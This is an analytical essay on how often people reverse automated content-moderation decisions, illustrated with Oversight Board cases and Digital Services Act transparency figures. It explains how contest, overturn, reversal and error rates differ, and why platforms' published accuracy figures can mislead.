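# How often people reverse provisional decisions made by AI, and how to keep the review real

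## What a provisional decision is and how it becomes final

A provisional action is one that an automated system takes or proposes and that a person can undo or refuse. Many organisations let software act first in this way. For example, software might take down a social media post, refuse a benefits payment, or move a patient down a hospital's list. A coding agent (a program that writes and changes software largely by itself) might merge a change into a company's code. Whether human review protects anyone depends on how often people undo or refuse these actions, and on whether they do so in the right cases.

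*Colombian police cartoon* (Oversight Board, 2022) describes a Facebook comment that went through every stage. In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a user replied to someone's post with a cartoon of the national police crest, redrawn to show three officers beating a figure on the ground. Sixteen months later, in January 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed the comment, which had three views and no complaints. A reviewer had mistakenly added the picture to a Media Matching Service bank, a store of digital fingerprints of forbidden images, and the matching software had found the user's copy. The user, confused about the reason for the removal, appealed. Meta kept the comment down but changed its grounds from its rule on dangerous organisations to its rule on violence and incitement. The case then went to the Oversight Board, which hears appeals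 from Meta's users and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the cartoon again, found that it broke no rule, and restored the comment about a month after removing it.

The same banked image had led to the removal of other people's posts too. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 times, which puts the Colombian user among the five who lost. Each successful appeal restored a single post but left the image in the bank, where it could trigger more removals. The number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had taken the image out. Meta reversed the remaining removals only after the Board stepped in. The Board advised Meta to re-check banked images when users often win appeals against their removal, which Meta agreed to do in part, according to its *Oversight Board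 Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

### Acting first, asking first, and waiting for objections

The cartoon came down at once and stayed down until someone reversed the removal. Under this act-first arrangement, an action stands if no one objects, which caused most of the trouble in the Colombian case.

Under an approval arrangement, the system only proposes actions. For example, a coding agent submits a change, which takes effect only after an engineer accepts it. If nobody responds, the action doesn't happen. This is often safer, but a good proposal can sit in a queue for weeks, and a reviewer with a long queue has a reason to rush.

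An objection period separates a provisional decision from a final one. For example, a benefits office might write to a claimant that her payments will stop in 30 days unless she objects. The payments continue during those 30 days, then stop even if she never opened the letter.

Real systems combine approval steps with act-first steps, so a person may have approved one step but not the next. By Meta's account, two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of the kind that caught the cartoon, but they approve only its entry into the bank. Every removal that followed was act-first, and no person looked at the Colombian comment before it disappeared. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution apart. The cartoon illustrates why, since human approval of the picture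 did not cover the removal of the comment.

Deadlines can also work against the person who complains. In *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (Oversight Board, 2024), a user reported an AI-made image of an Indian woman as pornography. Meta's system automatically closed the report after 48 hours because no reviewer had reached it. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal as well. The image stayed up until Meta removed it after the Board chose the case.

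### Who starts the review

In most act-first systems, the person affected has to start the review. They must learn of the action, understand it well enough to object, find the form and think the effort worthwhile. If any of this fails, the action becomes final without anyone having judged it. When an author doesn't contest the removal of their content, an outsider can't tell whether the removal was correct and the author accepted it, or it was wrong and the author didn't bother to object.

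In other cases, an organisation assigns a reviewer, such as a doctor who sees every risk score, a caseworker who signs every refusal, or an engineer who reads every change. The person affected doesn't have to do anything. But the reviewer's attention can fail, and three terms describe how. Automation bias is following a machine's output against other evidence, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The default effect is people's tendency to stick with whatever happens if they do nothing. A rubber stamp is a review that approves almost everything, regardless of merit. Researchers have studied how strong these tendencies are among professionals.

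An auditor can also start a review, without waiting for a complaint or a queue. In a random audit, someone carefully rechecks actions drawn by chance, including those that nobody contested. The Oversight Board recommended this in an early decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, about an Instagram post that Meta (then called Facebook) had wrongly removed in October 2020. It asked the company to continuously examine a representative sample of automated removals "to reverse and learn from enforcement mistakes". Meta replied that it already did such work, but it published nothing to demonstrate this, as the Oversight Board noted in *Breast Self Exam* (2024).

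Since December 2025, Meta has published estimates of the share of its actions on content that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff sample the content Meta has acted on and label each item as breaking the rules or not. Sometimes two people label an item and a third settles disagreements. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct in the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake by Meta's own labelling. These figures combine removals by software with removals by human reviewers, so they do not show the error rate of the software alone.

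This kind of audit measures how many mistakes there are but does much less to correct them. Even if Meta restored every wrongly removed post in the sample, those outside it would stay down.

### Five rates, and one day's removals

Discussions of human review go wrong most often because people compare percentages of different things. An invented example shows the difference. Software removes 1,000 posts in a day. A careful check of all of them would find that 100 broke no rule. Users appeal 50 of the removals, and reviewers restore 30 posts. Of those 30, 27 had broken no rule and 3 had, so the reviewers restored 3 posts by mistake. Nobody reopens the other 970 removals, so they stand.

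| Term | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Contest rate | Share of provisional actions that someone challenges or opens for review | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
| Overturn rate | Share of reviewed actions that the reviewer undoes | 30 of 50, or 60% |
| Reversal rate | Share of all provisional actions that end up undone, reviewed or not | 30 of 1,000, or 3% |
| Error rate | Share of all provisional actions that are wrong by the standard the reviewer should apply | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
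| Catch rate | Share of wrong actions that human review stops or undoes | 27 of 100, or 27% |

The platform could announce that people reverse only 3% of its removals, and a critic could answer that 60% of appeals succeed. Both would be telling the truth, but you couldn't tell from either figure that 73 people have lost posts that broke no rule. Working out when you can infer errors from reversals takes some algebra, and usually a sample of the cases that nobody contested.

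The overturn rate for the Colombian cartoon was 98%. The contest rate is unknown because Meta barred the Board from disclosing how many posts were removed for matching the banked image. Meta said the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. This objection has some merit, since one bad entry is weak evidence about the average entry in a bank. But the count would have shown how many people lost a post for each one who appealed, which is what readers most need to know to interpret the 98%. The reversal rate depends on when it is measured. Before the Board took the case, it included only the removals overturned on appeal. Afterwards it was 100%, because Meta reversed all the remaining removals in bulk, including those no user had contested.

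### Speed, with a promise of correction

The advantage of acting before human review is speed. In the breast cancer case, even the Oversight Board, a steady critic of Meta's automation, accepted that software may need to remove child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent before a person reviews them, because leaving them up does immediate harm. The Board still wanted audits and a way to appeal to a person.

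A company can also justify removing posts on weaker evidence more easily if its mistakes can be corrected. A classifier, a program that sorts posts into permitted and forbidden, gives each post a confidence score, and the company chooses the score above which it removes posts. After the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023, Meta lowered that threshold for violent and graphic content from Israel and Gaza. As the Oversight Board explains in *Al-Shifa Hospital*, the change let fewer forbidden posts through but removed more permitted ones by mistake. This trade-off is much easier to defend if the mistakes are corrected, and correcting mistakes may soon matter more. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would cut back on outside moderators and rely on newer AI systems to detect and remove posts, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People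 would keep a role in "the most complex, high-impact decisions", including appeals by users whose accounts Meta has disabled, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*.

A wrong provisional decision is reversed only if someone notices it, contests it, and gets a fresh judgment. Each step has failed in documented cases.

Whether people notice a wrong decision depends partly on what the company tells them. In the breast cancer case, the notice cited Instagram's general guidelines, which did not mention the exception for breast cancer awareness that covered the post. The company also did not tell users when software had made the decision. A user who reads such a notice may well conclude that the rules forbid what they allow. Facebook itself learned of the error only through the Board.

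The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments for *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first case on permanently disabling an account. Many commenters wrote that they had been unable to appeal or never got an explanation. Others believed that no human had looked at their case, even on appeal. People who write to the Board about lost accounts are not a random sample, and some presumably earned their bans, so the comments don't show how common the problem is. But in the situation they describe, a low contest rate would not be evidence that the bans were right.

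The third condition, a fresh judgment, is the one I would expect designers to take for granted, and it fails in two different ways.

In the Al-Shifa case, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza, and software removed it. The user appealed, but software rejected the appeal without human review because Meta's classifiers gave a high confidence score that the video broke the rules.

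Human review does not guarantee a correct decision either. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls On Meta To Protect Content On Women's Safety* describes two cases, from India and Brazil, in which human reviewers removed videos that women had filmed of sexual harassment on buses. Several reviewers assessed each video, and the appeals failed. Meta reversed the decisions only when the Board selected the cases. In the Brazilian case, internal guidance required reviewers to remove the video, so another reviewer with the same guidance would have made the same mistake.

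Appeals that depend on an exception to a rule seem to need human review most, and the Oversight Board has long asked Meta to prioritize them for it. Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible when the Board published *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026). That decision covered five posts that Meta had wrongly removed and restored only after the Board raised them.

### What a reversal cannot undo

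When Facebook restored the breast cancer post, it told the Board that there was nothing left to decide because the user and the company now agreed. The Board refused to drop the case. The post was part of "Pink October", a month-long awareness campaign, and Facebook didn't restore it until early December, after the campaign had ended. "Irreversible harm still occurred in this case", the Board wrote. A table of reversal rates would count this removal as a success for the appeals system and leave out that harm.

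Reversals can also be partial. Meta restored the Al-Shifa video behind a warning screen but excluded it from recommendations, so fewer people would see it than before the removal. A full reversal must also undo any penalties attached to the removal. Meta normally records a "strike" against the account, and enough strikes lead to restrictions and eventually a ban. During the Gaza war, the company withheld strikes for removals that its matching banks made automatically, so a mistaken removal would not count toward a ban. The Board welcomed this but thought it insufficient, because it did not help the person whose video was missing while the news was fresh.

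## What a reversal rate does and does not measure

On the invented day of removals, users appealed 5% of them and reviewers restored 60% of the appealed posts, so 3% of all removals ended in reversal. As long as people undo actions only through review, the three rates always fit together in this way:

> reversal rate = contest rate × overturn rate

If a company also undoes actions in bulk, as Meta did with the remaining removals of the Colombian cartoon, it has to add those reversals to the right-hand side.

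Splitting the reversal rate into the contest rate and the overturn rate is most useful when the numbers change. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled from one quarter to the next in late 2024. The number of appeals stayed level, and the number of successful appeals more than doubled. So the contest rate roughly halved and the overturn rate more than doubled, but the reversal rate, the only figure many people would look at, changed less than either.

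Errors appear nowhere in that product. To bring them in, split the actions into wrong ones and right ones. Reviewers undo some of the wrong actions, and by mistake they undo some of the right ones too:

> reversal rate = (error rate × catch rate) + (share of actions that are right × share of right actions undone)

The same sum is easier to read as bookkeeping, with every term a share of all actions:

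> reversal rate = error rate − wrong actions that stand + right actions undone

For the invented day, this gives 10% − 7.3% + 0.3% = 3%. Anyone who reads a reversal rate as an error rate assumes that the last two terms are zero or cancel out.

They can be far from cancelling out. Suppose two benefits offices each let software refuse 10,000 claims. The software is wrong 400 times at Office A and 3,000 times at Office B. Office A's letters explain each refusal, so most people with a good case recognise the mistake and object. Office B's letters give only a code number, so its claimants can't tell a wrong refusal from a right one, and one in ten objects whether or not the refusal was wrong.

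| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals (error rate) | 400 (4%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Objections to wrong refusals | 300 | 300 |
| Objections to right refusals | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong refusals undone | 280 | 280 |
| Right refusals undone | 20 | 20 |
| Contest rate | 10% | 10% |
| Overturn rate | 30% | 30% |
| Reversal rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 120 | 2,720 |
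| Catch rate | 70% | 9.3% |

Every rate that can be computed from appeal records is the same for both offices. The offices differ only in how many of their 9,000 uncontested refusals were wrong, with 100 in Office A and 2,700 in Office B.

Algebra can turn a reversal rate back into an error rate, but only for someone who already knows how good the review is. If *u* is the share of right actions that reviewers undo, then:

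> error rate = (reversal rate − *u*) ÷ (catch rate − *u*)

For Office A, *u* is about 0.2%, and 2.8 divided by 69.8 gives back the 4%. But calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many actions were wrong, which is the number the calculation is meant to find. Checking a sample that includes uncontested actions solves this problem.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

In both offices 30% of objections succeed. That happens to equal Office B's error rate, and it is more than seven times Office A's. If reviewers made no mistakes, the relation would be:

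> overturn rate = error rate × (contest rate among wrong actions ÷ contest rate among all actions)

The ratio is 7.5 in Office A because people there object when they have reason to, and 1 in Office B because people there object whether or not they have reason to.

A good appeals system should look like Office A. People who lose a case tend to know something about whether a mistake occurred, so letting them start the appeal directs the higher court to the cases that need review. Shavell (2010) gives this as the basic reason for having appeals. The better the losing parties are at picking out mistaken decisions, the further the overturn rate rises above the error rate.

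Lawsuits show another kind of selection, since the cases that go to trial tend to be close calls. In a model published by the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein in 1984, each side estimates how far the facts lie from the legal standard. They go to trial only if the plaintiff is more optimistic than the defendant by enough to outweigh the savings from settling. Klerman and Lee give an example in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. A plaintiff who thinks the case lies exactly at the legal standard puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50%, while a defendant whose reading of the facts is one standard deviation more favourable to the defence puts it at 16%. When the case is far from the standard, the same disagreement about the facts yields estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, and the parties settle.

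Priest and Klein concluded that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials under certain conditions, whatever the law required, and that nobody could infer anything about the law or the cases from the win rate. Klerman and Lee find strong support for Priest and Klein's claim that trials are an unrepresentative sample of disputes, but only modest support for the 50% prediction, and they reject the claim that win rates are uninformative. The model only partly applies to appeals against removed posts, because these take a few minutes and involve no settlement talks. Overturn rates probably also contain some information, but extracting it requires knowing who appeals and why.

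The design of the appeal form also affects the reversal rate. *AppealMod* (Atreja et al., 2023) describes a field experiment in which some users had to complete an extra step before human moderators considered their appeals. Moderators granted 42 appeals with the extra step and 48 without it, a difference well within chance. The users who gave up were mostly those who were unlikely to succeed. Fewer weak appeals reached the moderators, so the share of reviewed appeals that succeeded must have gone up, although the original decisions were no different.

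New evidence can also lead to a reversal when the original decision was correct. For example, a claimant may be correctly refused on the papers she sent, then correctly approved when she sends a missing payslip.

The second reviewer may also apply a different standard. A platform might restore posts whenever there is doubt, or out of goodwill. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that settles disputes between users and platforms, overturned the platform in more than three-quarters of its decisions. In some of these, it ruled for the user because the platform had not sent the content, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. A default ruling is a sensible penalty for a platform that doesn't cooperate, but it doesn't establish that the platform was wrong. The second standard can also be harder on the person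 appealing. Criminal appeal courts, for example, often uphold a conviction despite a legal mistake if they think the mistake made no difference.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges online platforms to report on their moderation. In a blog post, Maynard finds that large platforms reversed their original decision in 39.1% of the complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. That overturn rate is compatible with an error rate of 2% or of 40%. For this and the reasons above, it is a mistake to call the overturn rate "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate", as Maynard does.

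### What successful appeals can prove

Successful appeals can still establish something about errors, even when the people who appeal are wholly unrepresentative. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta that reports no platform's results, give up on estimating the number of wrongful removals and look for a minimum instead. Under four assumptions, a platform has made at least as many wrongful removals as it has reversed on appeal:

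- Every reversal in the count belongs to a removal in the group under study, for example all automatic removals for hate speech in German in March.
- Each removal counts at most once.
- The second reviewer saw the same evidence and context as the software, and applied the same version of the rules just as strictly.
- When the reviewer grants an appeal, the removal really was wrong by the platform's own standard.

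The first two assumptions imply that each reversal corresponds to a different removal in the group. The other two imply that each of those removals was wrong. So there are at least as many wrongful removals in the group as reversals.

The number of reversals is a minimum for the number of wrong decisions, no matter who appeals. If only angry people appeal, or only people with lawyers, the minimum will be lower than it could have been, but it will still be valid. A count taken halfway through the appeal period is also a minimum, so a platform can check it every day without raising the risk of a false alarm. If reviewers wrongly reject good appeals, that too only lowers the count.

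"Wrong" here means only that a decision went against the platform's guidance. If the guidance itself is mistaken, as in the Brazilian harassment case, a reviewer who follows it rejects the appeal, and the removal is not counted as wrong.

The last two assumptions will rarely hold exactly, because some reversals are not real admissions of error. A reviewer makes a mistake, a user supplies new evidence, the rules change, or the platform restores a post out of goodwill. Agarwal and colleagues write ε (epsilon) for the share of such reversals. If *R* is the number of reversals and *F* the number of wrongful removals, the corrected result is:

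> *F* ≥ (1 − ε) × *R*

In each of the benefits offices, 20 of the 300 reversals were mistakes, so ε is 6.7% and the minimum is 280 wrong refusals. That minimum is fairly informative for Office A, which had 400 wrong refusals, but nearly useless for Office B, which had 3,000.

The minimum can show that a platform has broken a promise. Suppose a platform announces an error budget of 3%, meaning that at most 3% of its removals in a given group will be wrong. It then removes 1,000,000 posts in that group and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. If every reversal was a real admission of error, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform has missed its target.

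That conclusion would fail if at least 17,000 of the 47,000 reversals, or 36.2%, were false admissions, because the budget allows 30,000 wrongful removals. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even value rather than trying to measure ε. Readers can then judge whether a platform is likely to be wrong about more than a third of the appeals it grants. A platform that wants to measure ε can have someone judge a sample of granted appeals again, without knowing how the first appeal ended.

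The finding can also come early. In this illustration, the platform passes 30,000 reversals when about 64% of the successful appeals have come in. If it were heading for a total of 150,000 reversals, it would pass 30,000 when only 20% had come in. Worse systems therefore exceed their budgets sooner, provided that people appeal.

A platform can no longer dispute the result by arguing that the people who complain are untypical, but it can still argue that the target was only an aspiration or a long-run average, or that the reversals and the removals come from different groups. Agarwal and colleagues think a mismatch between groups is the most likely reason for an apparent breach, and published figures suggest this concern is justified. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) notes that some complaints concern posts Meta acted on in an earlier period, and that restored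 posts can outnumber complaints. Dividing one column of such a report by another can therefore suggest a breach that never happened. Counting restorations from a bulk sweep can do the same, because the sweep may restore posts that the platform had removed correctly.

Staying within an error budget proves very little. Office B could announce an error budget of 5%, pass the check with 3% reversals, and still be wrong 30% of the time. In some groups, the check cannot detect anything. If users may appeal only 20,000 of a million removals, reversals can never exceed 2%, however bad the removals are, so they can never breach a 3% budget. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to label such groups "uninformative" instead of clean, under a rule set in advance. They also acknowledge that the check gives less protection to people who appeal less, and that it cannot test for discrimination.

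### Why adding an audit does not complete the check

Agarwal and colleagues first built a check that compares reversals with the results of an audit, then showed that it doesn't detect bad moderation. The audit estimates the error rate with a margin of uncertainty, and the check raises an alarm if there are more reversals than the top of that margin would predict.

To see why, suppose that Office B's auditors put the error rate between 27% and 33%, so the alarm goes off if reversals exceed 33% of refusals. If the four assumptions hold, reversals can't exceed the true error rate. The alarm can therefore go off only if the true rate is above 33%, which means the auditors' range was too low. With a standard 95% interval, that happens at most 2.5% of the time, however good or bad the software is.

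If the software gets worse and the audit detects this, the range also moves up. An error rate of 40%, for example, might give a range of 37% to 43%. The alarm is then even harder to set off, and the office could deteriorate for years without triggering it.

An alarm of this kind is still useful because it shows that either the audit missed the true value or one of the assumptions failed, for instance because two databases describe different removals. Neither is evidence about the quality of the decisions. Checking many groups at once also produces alarms by chance. With 20 independent groups and a 2.5% chance of an alarm in each, the chance of at least one alarm is about 40%.

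An office has to compare the audit with its target to know whether it met the target. The reversals provide a second test, which depends on the reviewers rather than the auditors' sample. If the software, reviewers and auditors all misread the rules in the same way, neither check will reveal the error.

### Accuracy computed from complaints

The DSA requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it doesn't define accuracy. The everyday meaning, the share of all decisions that are correct, works poorly because if one post in a hundred breaks the rules, software that removes nothing is right 99% of the time. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) therefore argue for interpreting accuracy as two measures. Precision is the share of removals that were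 correct, or one minus the error rate. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removes.

In the EU's reporting template, platforms now report their accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how they calculated each. Agarwal and colleagues point out that platforms can still compute accuracy from complaints, which takes almost no extra work because the records already exist.

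TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023) defined accuracy as the proportion of appealed videos and ads that TikTok did not reinstate, and gave a figure of about 94% for September 2023. The report for the following three months defined it as the proportion for which the original decision was "upheld or maintained", and gave 98.6%. The reported error rate had fallen from about 6% to 1.4%. The software may have improved, but the new wording could also cover decisions that nobody had appealed, and this alone could account for the fall.

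Meta has used an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions it later reversed. This is a reversal rate rather than an overturn rate, because the denominator includes uncontested actions. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram in the EU in the first half of 2025. Meta concedes that some restored posts had not been removed in error and that some errors stay uncorrected, but calls the figure "a directionally approximate indicator of accuracy". It may not show even whether accuracy is improving or worsening, because the reversal rate can fall while the error rate rises.

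If accuracy is defined as one minus the reversal rate, complaints can't be used to check it, because the two are the same measurement. This definition also rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose Office A tells its reviewers to grant half as many objections. Reversals fall from 300 to 150, and reported accuracy rises from 97% to 98.5%. The software still refuses the same people, but if the cut falls evenly, another 140 of them lose benefits they were entitled to. Making the objection form harder to find would have a similar effect.

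In 2019, a group of outside experts that Facebook had commissioned recommended publishing reversal rates, but said that "they should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy", as Davy recounts. Meta began publishing precision estimated from labelled samples more than six years later.

Even with a sampled estimate, successful appeals can't show that a platform missed its accuracy target, because the DSA makes platforms disclose how accurate they were without making them commit to a level beforehand. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish a target. Since a cautious company could choose one so lax that it would never miss it, they would require the company to publish the target it uses internally, with a reason for each change. This would help, although outsiders would have trouble verifying a company's internal targets.

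### What a published figure must contain

Agarwal and colleagues list what an outsider would need to check a platform's claims. Adapted to reversal rates in general, the list comes to this:

- The group of actions that the figure covers, including the subject, place and language, and whether software acted alone.
- The dates of those actions, and the last date on which a reversal could still count.
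- Four numbers for that same group: actions taken, actions open to challenge, actions challenged, and actions undone.
- The reasons for undoing them, with errors on the original evidence kept apart from new evidence, changed rules, goodwill, default rulings and bulk restorations.
- The source of any accuracy figure: a random sample, the complaint records, or the organisation's own assertion.
- Any target, with the date on which the organisation set it and a statement that it did so independently of the appeals.

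Even a complete set of these numbers covers only the actions someone contested, so a reader who wants the error rate also needs the result of a random audit.

A reversal rate depends on the mix of decisions it covers. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. An overall error rate would mostly describe spam, so Meta estimates precision separately for each type of violation before adding up the mistakes. Its automation overturn rate has the same problem. The rates for the EU's 24 official languages range from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese, yet the pooled rate is 4.1%. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the two sets of figures must cover different actions. The language figures cover only ordinary Facebook content.

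Since July 2025 the EU has required platforms to use a common template for transparency reports, which should make figures like these easier to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the new format from eight large platforms. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Some platforms' reports conflicted with the information they had given the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

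## Removed posts: appeals on large platforms

Besides making platforms report on their moderation, the Digital Services Act lays down the route that a contested removal takes.

Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, and that automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review. It later reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically.

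The platform must then send the user a statement of reasons, which explains what the platform did and which law or house rule it applied. Platforms also file an anonymised copy in a public database, as the European Commission explains in *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Statements cover suspended accounts and restricted posts as well as removals.

A user who disagrees can complain to the platform free of charge, and the Act forbids the platform from using software alone to decide the complaint. People who reported a post that the platform left up can use the same procedure.

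If the complaint fails, the user can turn to one of eleven certified out-of-court bodies or to a court. The platform pays the body's fee whoever wins, as Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, which only has to engage with it in good faith.

In February 2026, the European Commission reported that users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them (*Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026). In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. In that half-year, 99%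 of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law.

### Half a year on four platforms

The 30% is an overturn rate, which covers only contested decisions, so calculating the reversal rate also requires the number of decisions that nobody contested. Trujillo and colleagues counted the statements of reasons that each large social platform filed for the second half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tabulates complaints and their outcomes from the platforms' own reports. Dividing the number of complaints by the number of statements gives the contest rate, and dividing the number of reversals by the number of statements gives the reversal rate.

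| Platform | Statements of reasons | Complaints | Contest rate | Overturn rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169.3 million | 15.4 million | 9.1% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| Instagram | 53.2 million | 8.7 million | 16.3% | 39.9% | 6.5% |
| Facebook | 184.1 million | 6.6 million | 3.6% | 30.1% | 1.1% |
| YouTube | 51.9 million | 7.0 million | 13.5% | 9.6% | 1.3% |

Appeals come to about 8% of moderation decisions on these four platforms. Press reports have put the share at well below 1%, which is wrong for social media but could still be right for all services together, including online shops and search engines. Very large services reported about 63 million complaints in that half-year, which would be less than 1% only if they had made more than 6.3 billion decisions. The eight largest social platforms filed 630 million statements between them, so other kinds of service would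 have to have made nearly all the remaining decisions.

Search engines and shops distort the pooled overturn rate too. Google Search logged 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes, so Maynard left them out of the 39.1% average for the half-year. If Google rejected all of them, including them would lower the average to 28%. By contrast, the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions people complained about.

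YouTube's low overturn rate is harder to interpret. The Act lets platforms stop handling complaints from people who keep filing plainly unfounded ones, and YouTube imposed about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions of this kind. This could mean that YouTube receives unusually many baseless complaints or that its reviewers are unusually hard to persuade, and the counts are consistent with both.

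### What the denominators contain

The reversal rates in the table are less precise than their decimals suggest, because the platforms' half-yearly reports often don't match their filings in the public database. The European Commission expected the common template to make such mismatches easier to find (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026).

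Trujillo and colleagues compared the two counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms. These actions make up nearly all of the statements from TikTok and Meta. The next table shows the same reversals as a share of the actions in the platforms' reports. Its last column gives the error rate implied by the precision each platform reported for its automated moderation.

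| Platform | Own-initiative actions in the platform's report | Reversal rate on that count | Error rate implied by reported precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 6.2% | 3% |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 1.2% | 4% |
| YouTube, including ads | 78.2 million | 0.9% | 13.7% for users' content, 3.7% for ads |

For Meta's two platforms, the result is about the same whichever count is used. TikTok reported 90 million more actions than it filed in the database. It filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year, and half of its statements arrived more than 17 days after the decision, but it isn't clear how much of the gap this explains.

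The YouTube row in the first table mostly measures decisions about advertisements rather than removed videos, because about 94% of YouTube's statements concern advertisements. Only 170,000 statements describe actions YouTube took on its own initiative against users' content under its terms, whereas YouTube reported 30 million such actions. If every complaint that YouTube upheld concerned users' content, the reversal rate for that content would be 2.2%, compared with 1.3% in the table.

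Meta labelled about 75% of Facebook's statements and 86% of Instagram's simply as "account". That leaves about 7.4 million Instagram statements about posts and other content, fewer than the 8.7 million complaints. More than a million of those complaints must therefore have concerned accounts, earlier decisions or reports that Instagram had rejected, so these figures don't show how often Instagram restores a removed post.

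Complaints from people whose reports a platform rejected also inflate the contest rate by an unknown amount. Some companies count them separately. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, lists them as *Appeals by Reporters* and classed 94% of them as invalid because they didn't challenge a decision on an earlier report.

The overturn rates also combine reversals of software's decisions with reversals of people's, in proportions that are unknown at least for Meta. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Meta marked none of its statements that way, although it described extensive automated moderation in its reports.

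Data from some of the other platforms can hardly support a reversal rate. X reported 20.9 million own-initiative actions and filed no statements for them. Almost all the statements it did file described synthetic media that X had supposedly handled without automation on the day someone posted it, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Snapchat reported 19.8 million own-initiative actions and filed statements for 0.7 million. YouTube gave the recall of its automated moderation as 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads. Trujillo and colleagues can show that the two records conflict, but not which is closer to the truth, and they could not detect an action missing from both.

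### Does TikTok reverse more than it gets wrong?

TikTok stated that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". Its harmonised report lists this figure as precision, which implies that 2.4% of automated removals were wrong. Successful appeals set a minimum for wrong removals, which can be used to check the claim.

TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.36 million, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Automation made 152.6 million of the removals. If 2.4% of those were wrong, automation made 3.7 million mistakes. The other 4.7 million reinstatements would have to be videos that people removed, or videos that were rightly removed. For human error to explain all 4.7 million, people would have to have been wrong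 about one in five of the 22.7 million videos they removed.

But the two figures describe different populations:

- The 97.6% covers the EU over six months, and the reinstatements cover the world over three.
- The 97.6% covers automated decisions, while the reinstatements include videos that people removed.
- TikTok also moderates comments, live streams and ads, and the worldwide count includes only videos.
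- Some videos reinstated in the quarter may have come down before it began.
- TikTok reinstated the videos "after further review", which could include changes of policy or goodwill as well as errors.

The EU complaint figures remove the first mismatch. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the EU, which is 4.2% of its statements of reasons and 2.8% of the actions in its report, both above 2.4%. But measured against the actions in the report, the conflict would disappear if only about 13% of the reversals were something other than admissions of error, and complaints about rejected reports could easily account for that many. The conflict is therefore not yet established. TikTok could settle the question by publishing how many of its automated EU removals from a single month it later reversed, and why.

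Comparisons with TikTok's earlier reports are even less reliable. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) lists 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. Six months later, the company reported four times as many removals and an accuracy of 91.8%, alongside its 97.6% precision. Social Media Today attributed the rise in removals to more users and better detection, but TikTok's EU audience had grown by only about 5%. The common template took effect between the two periods, so a change in how TikTok counts seems more likely than a fourfold increase in rule-breaking.

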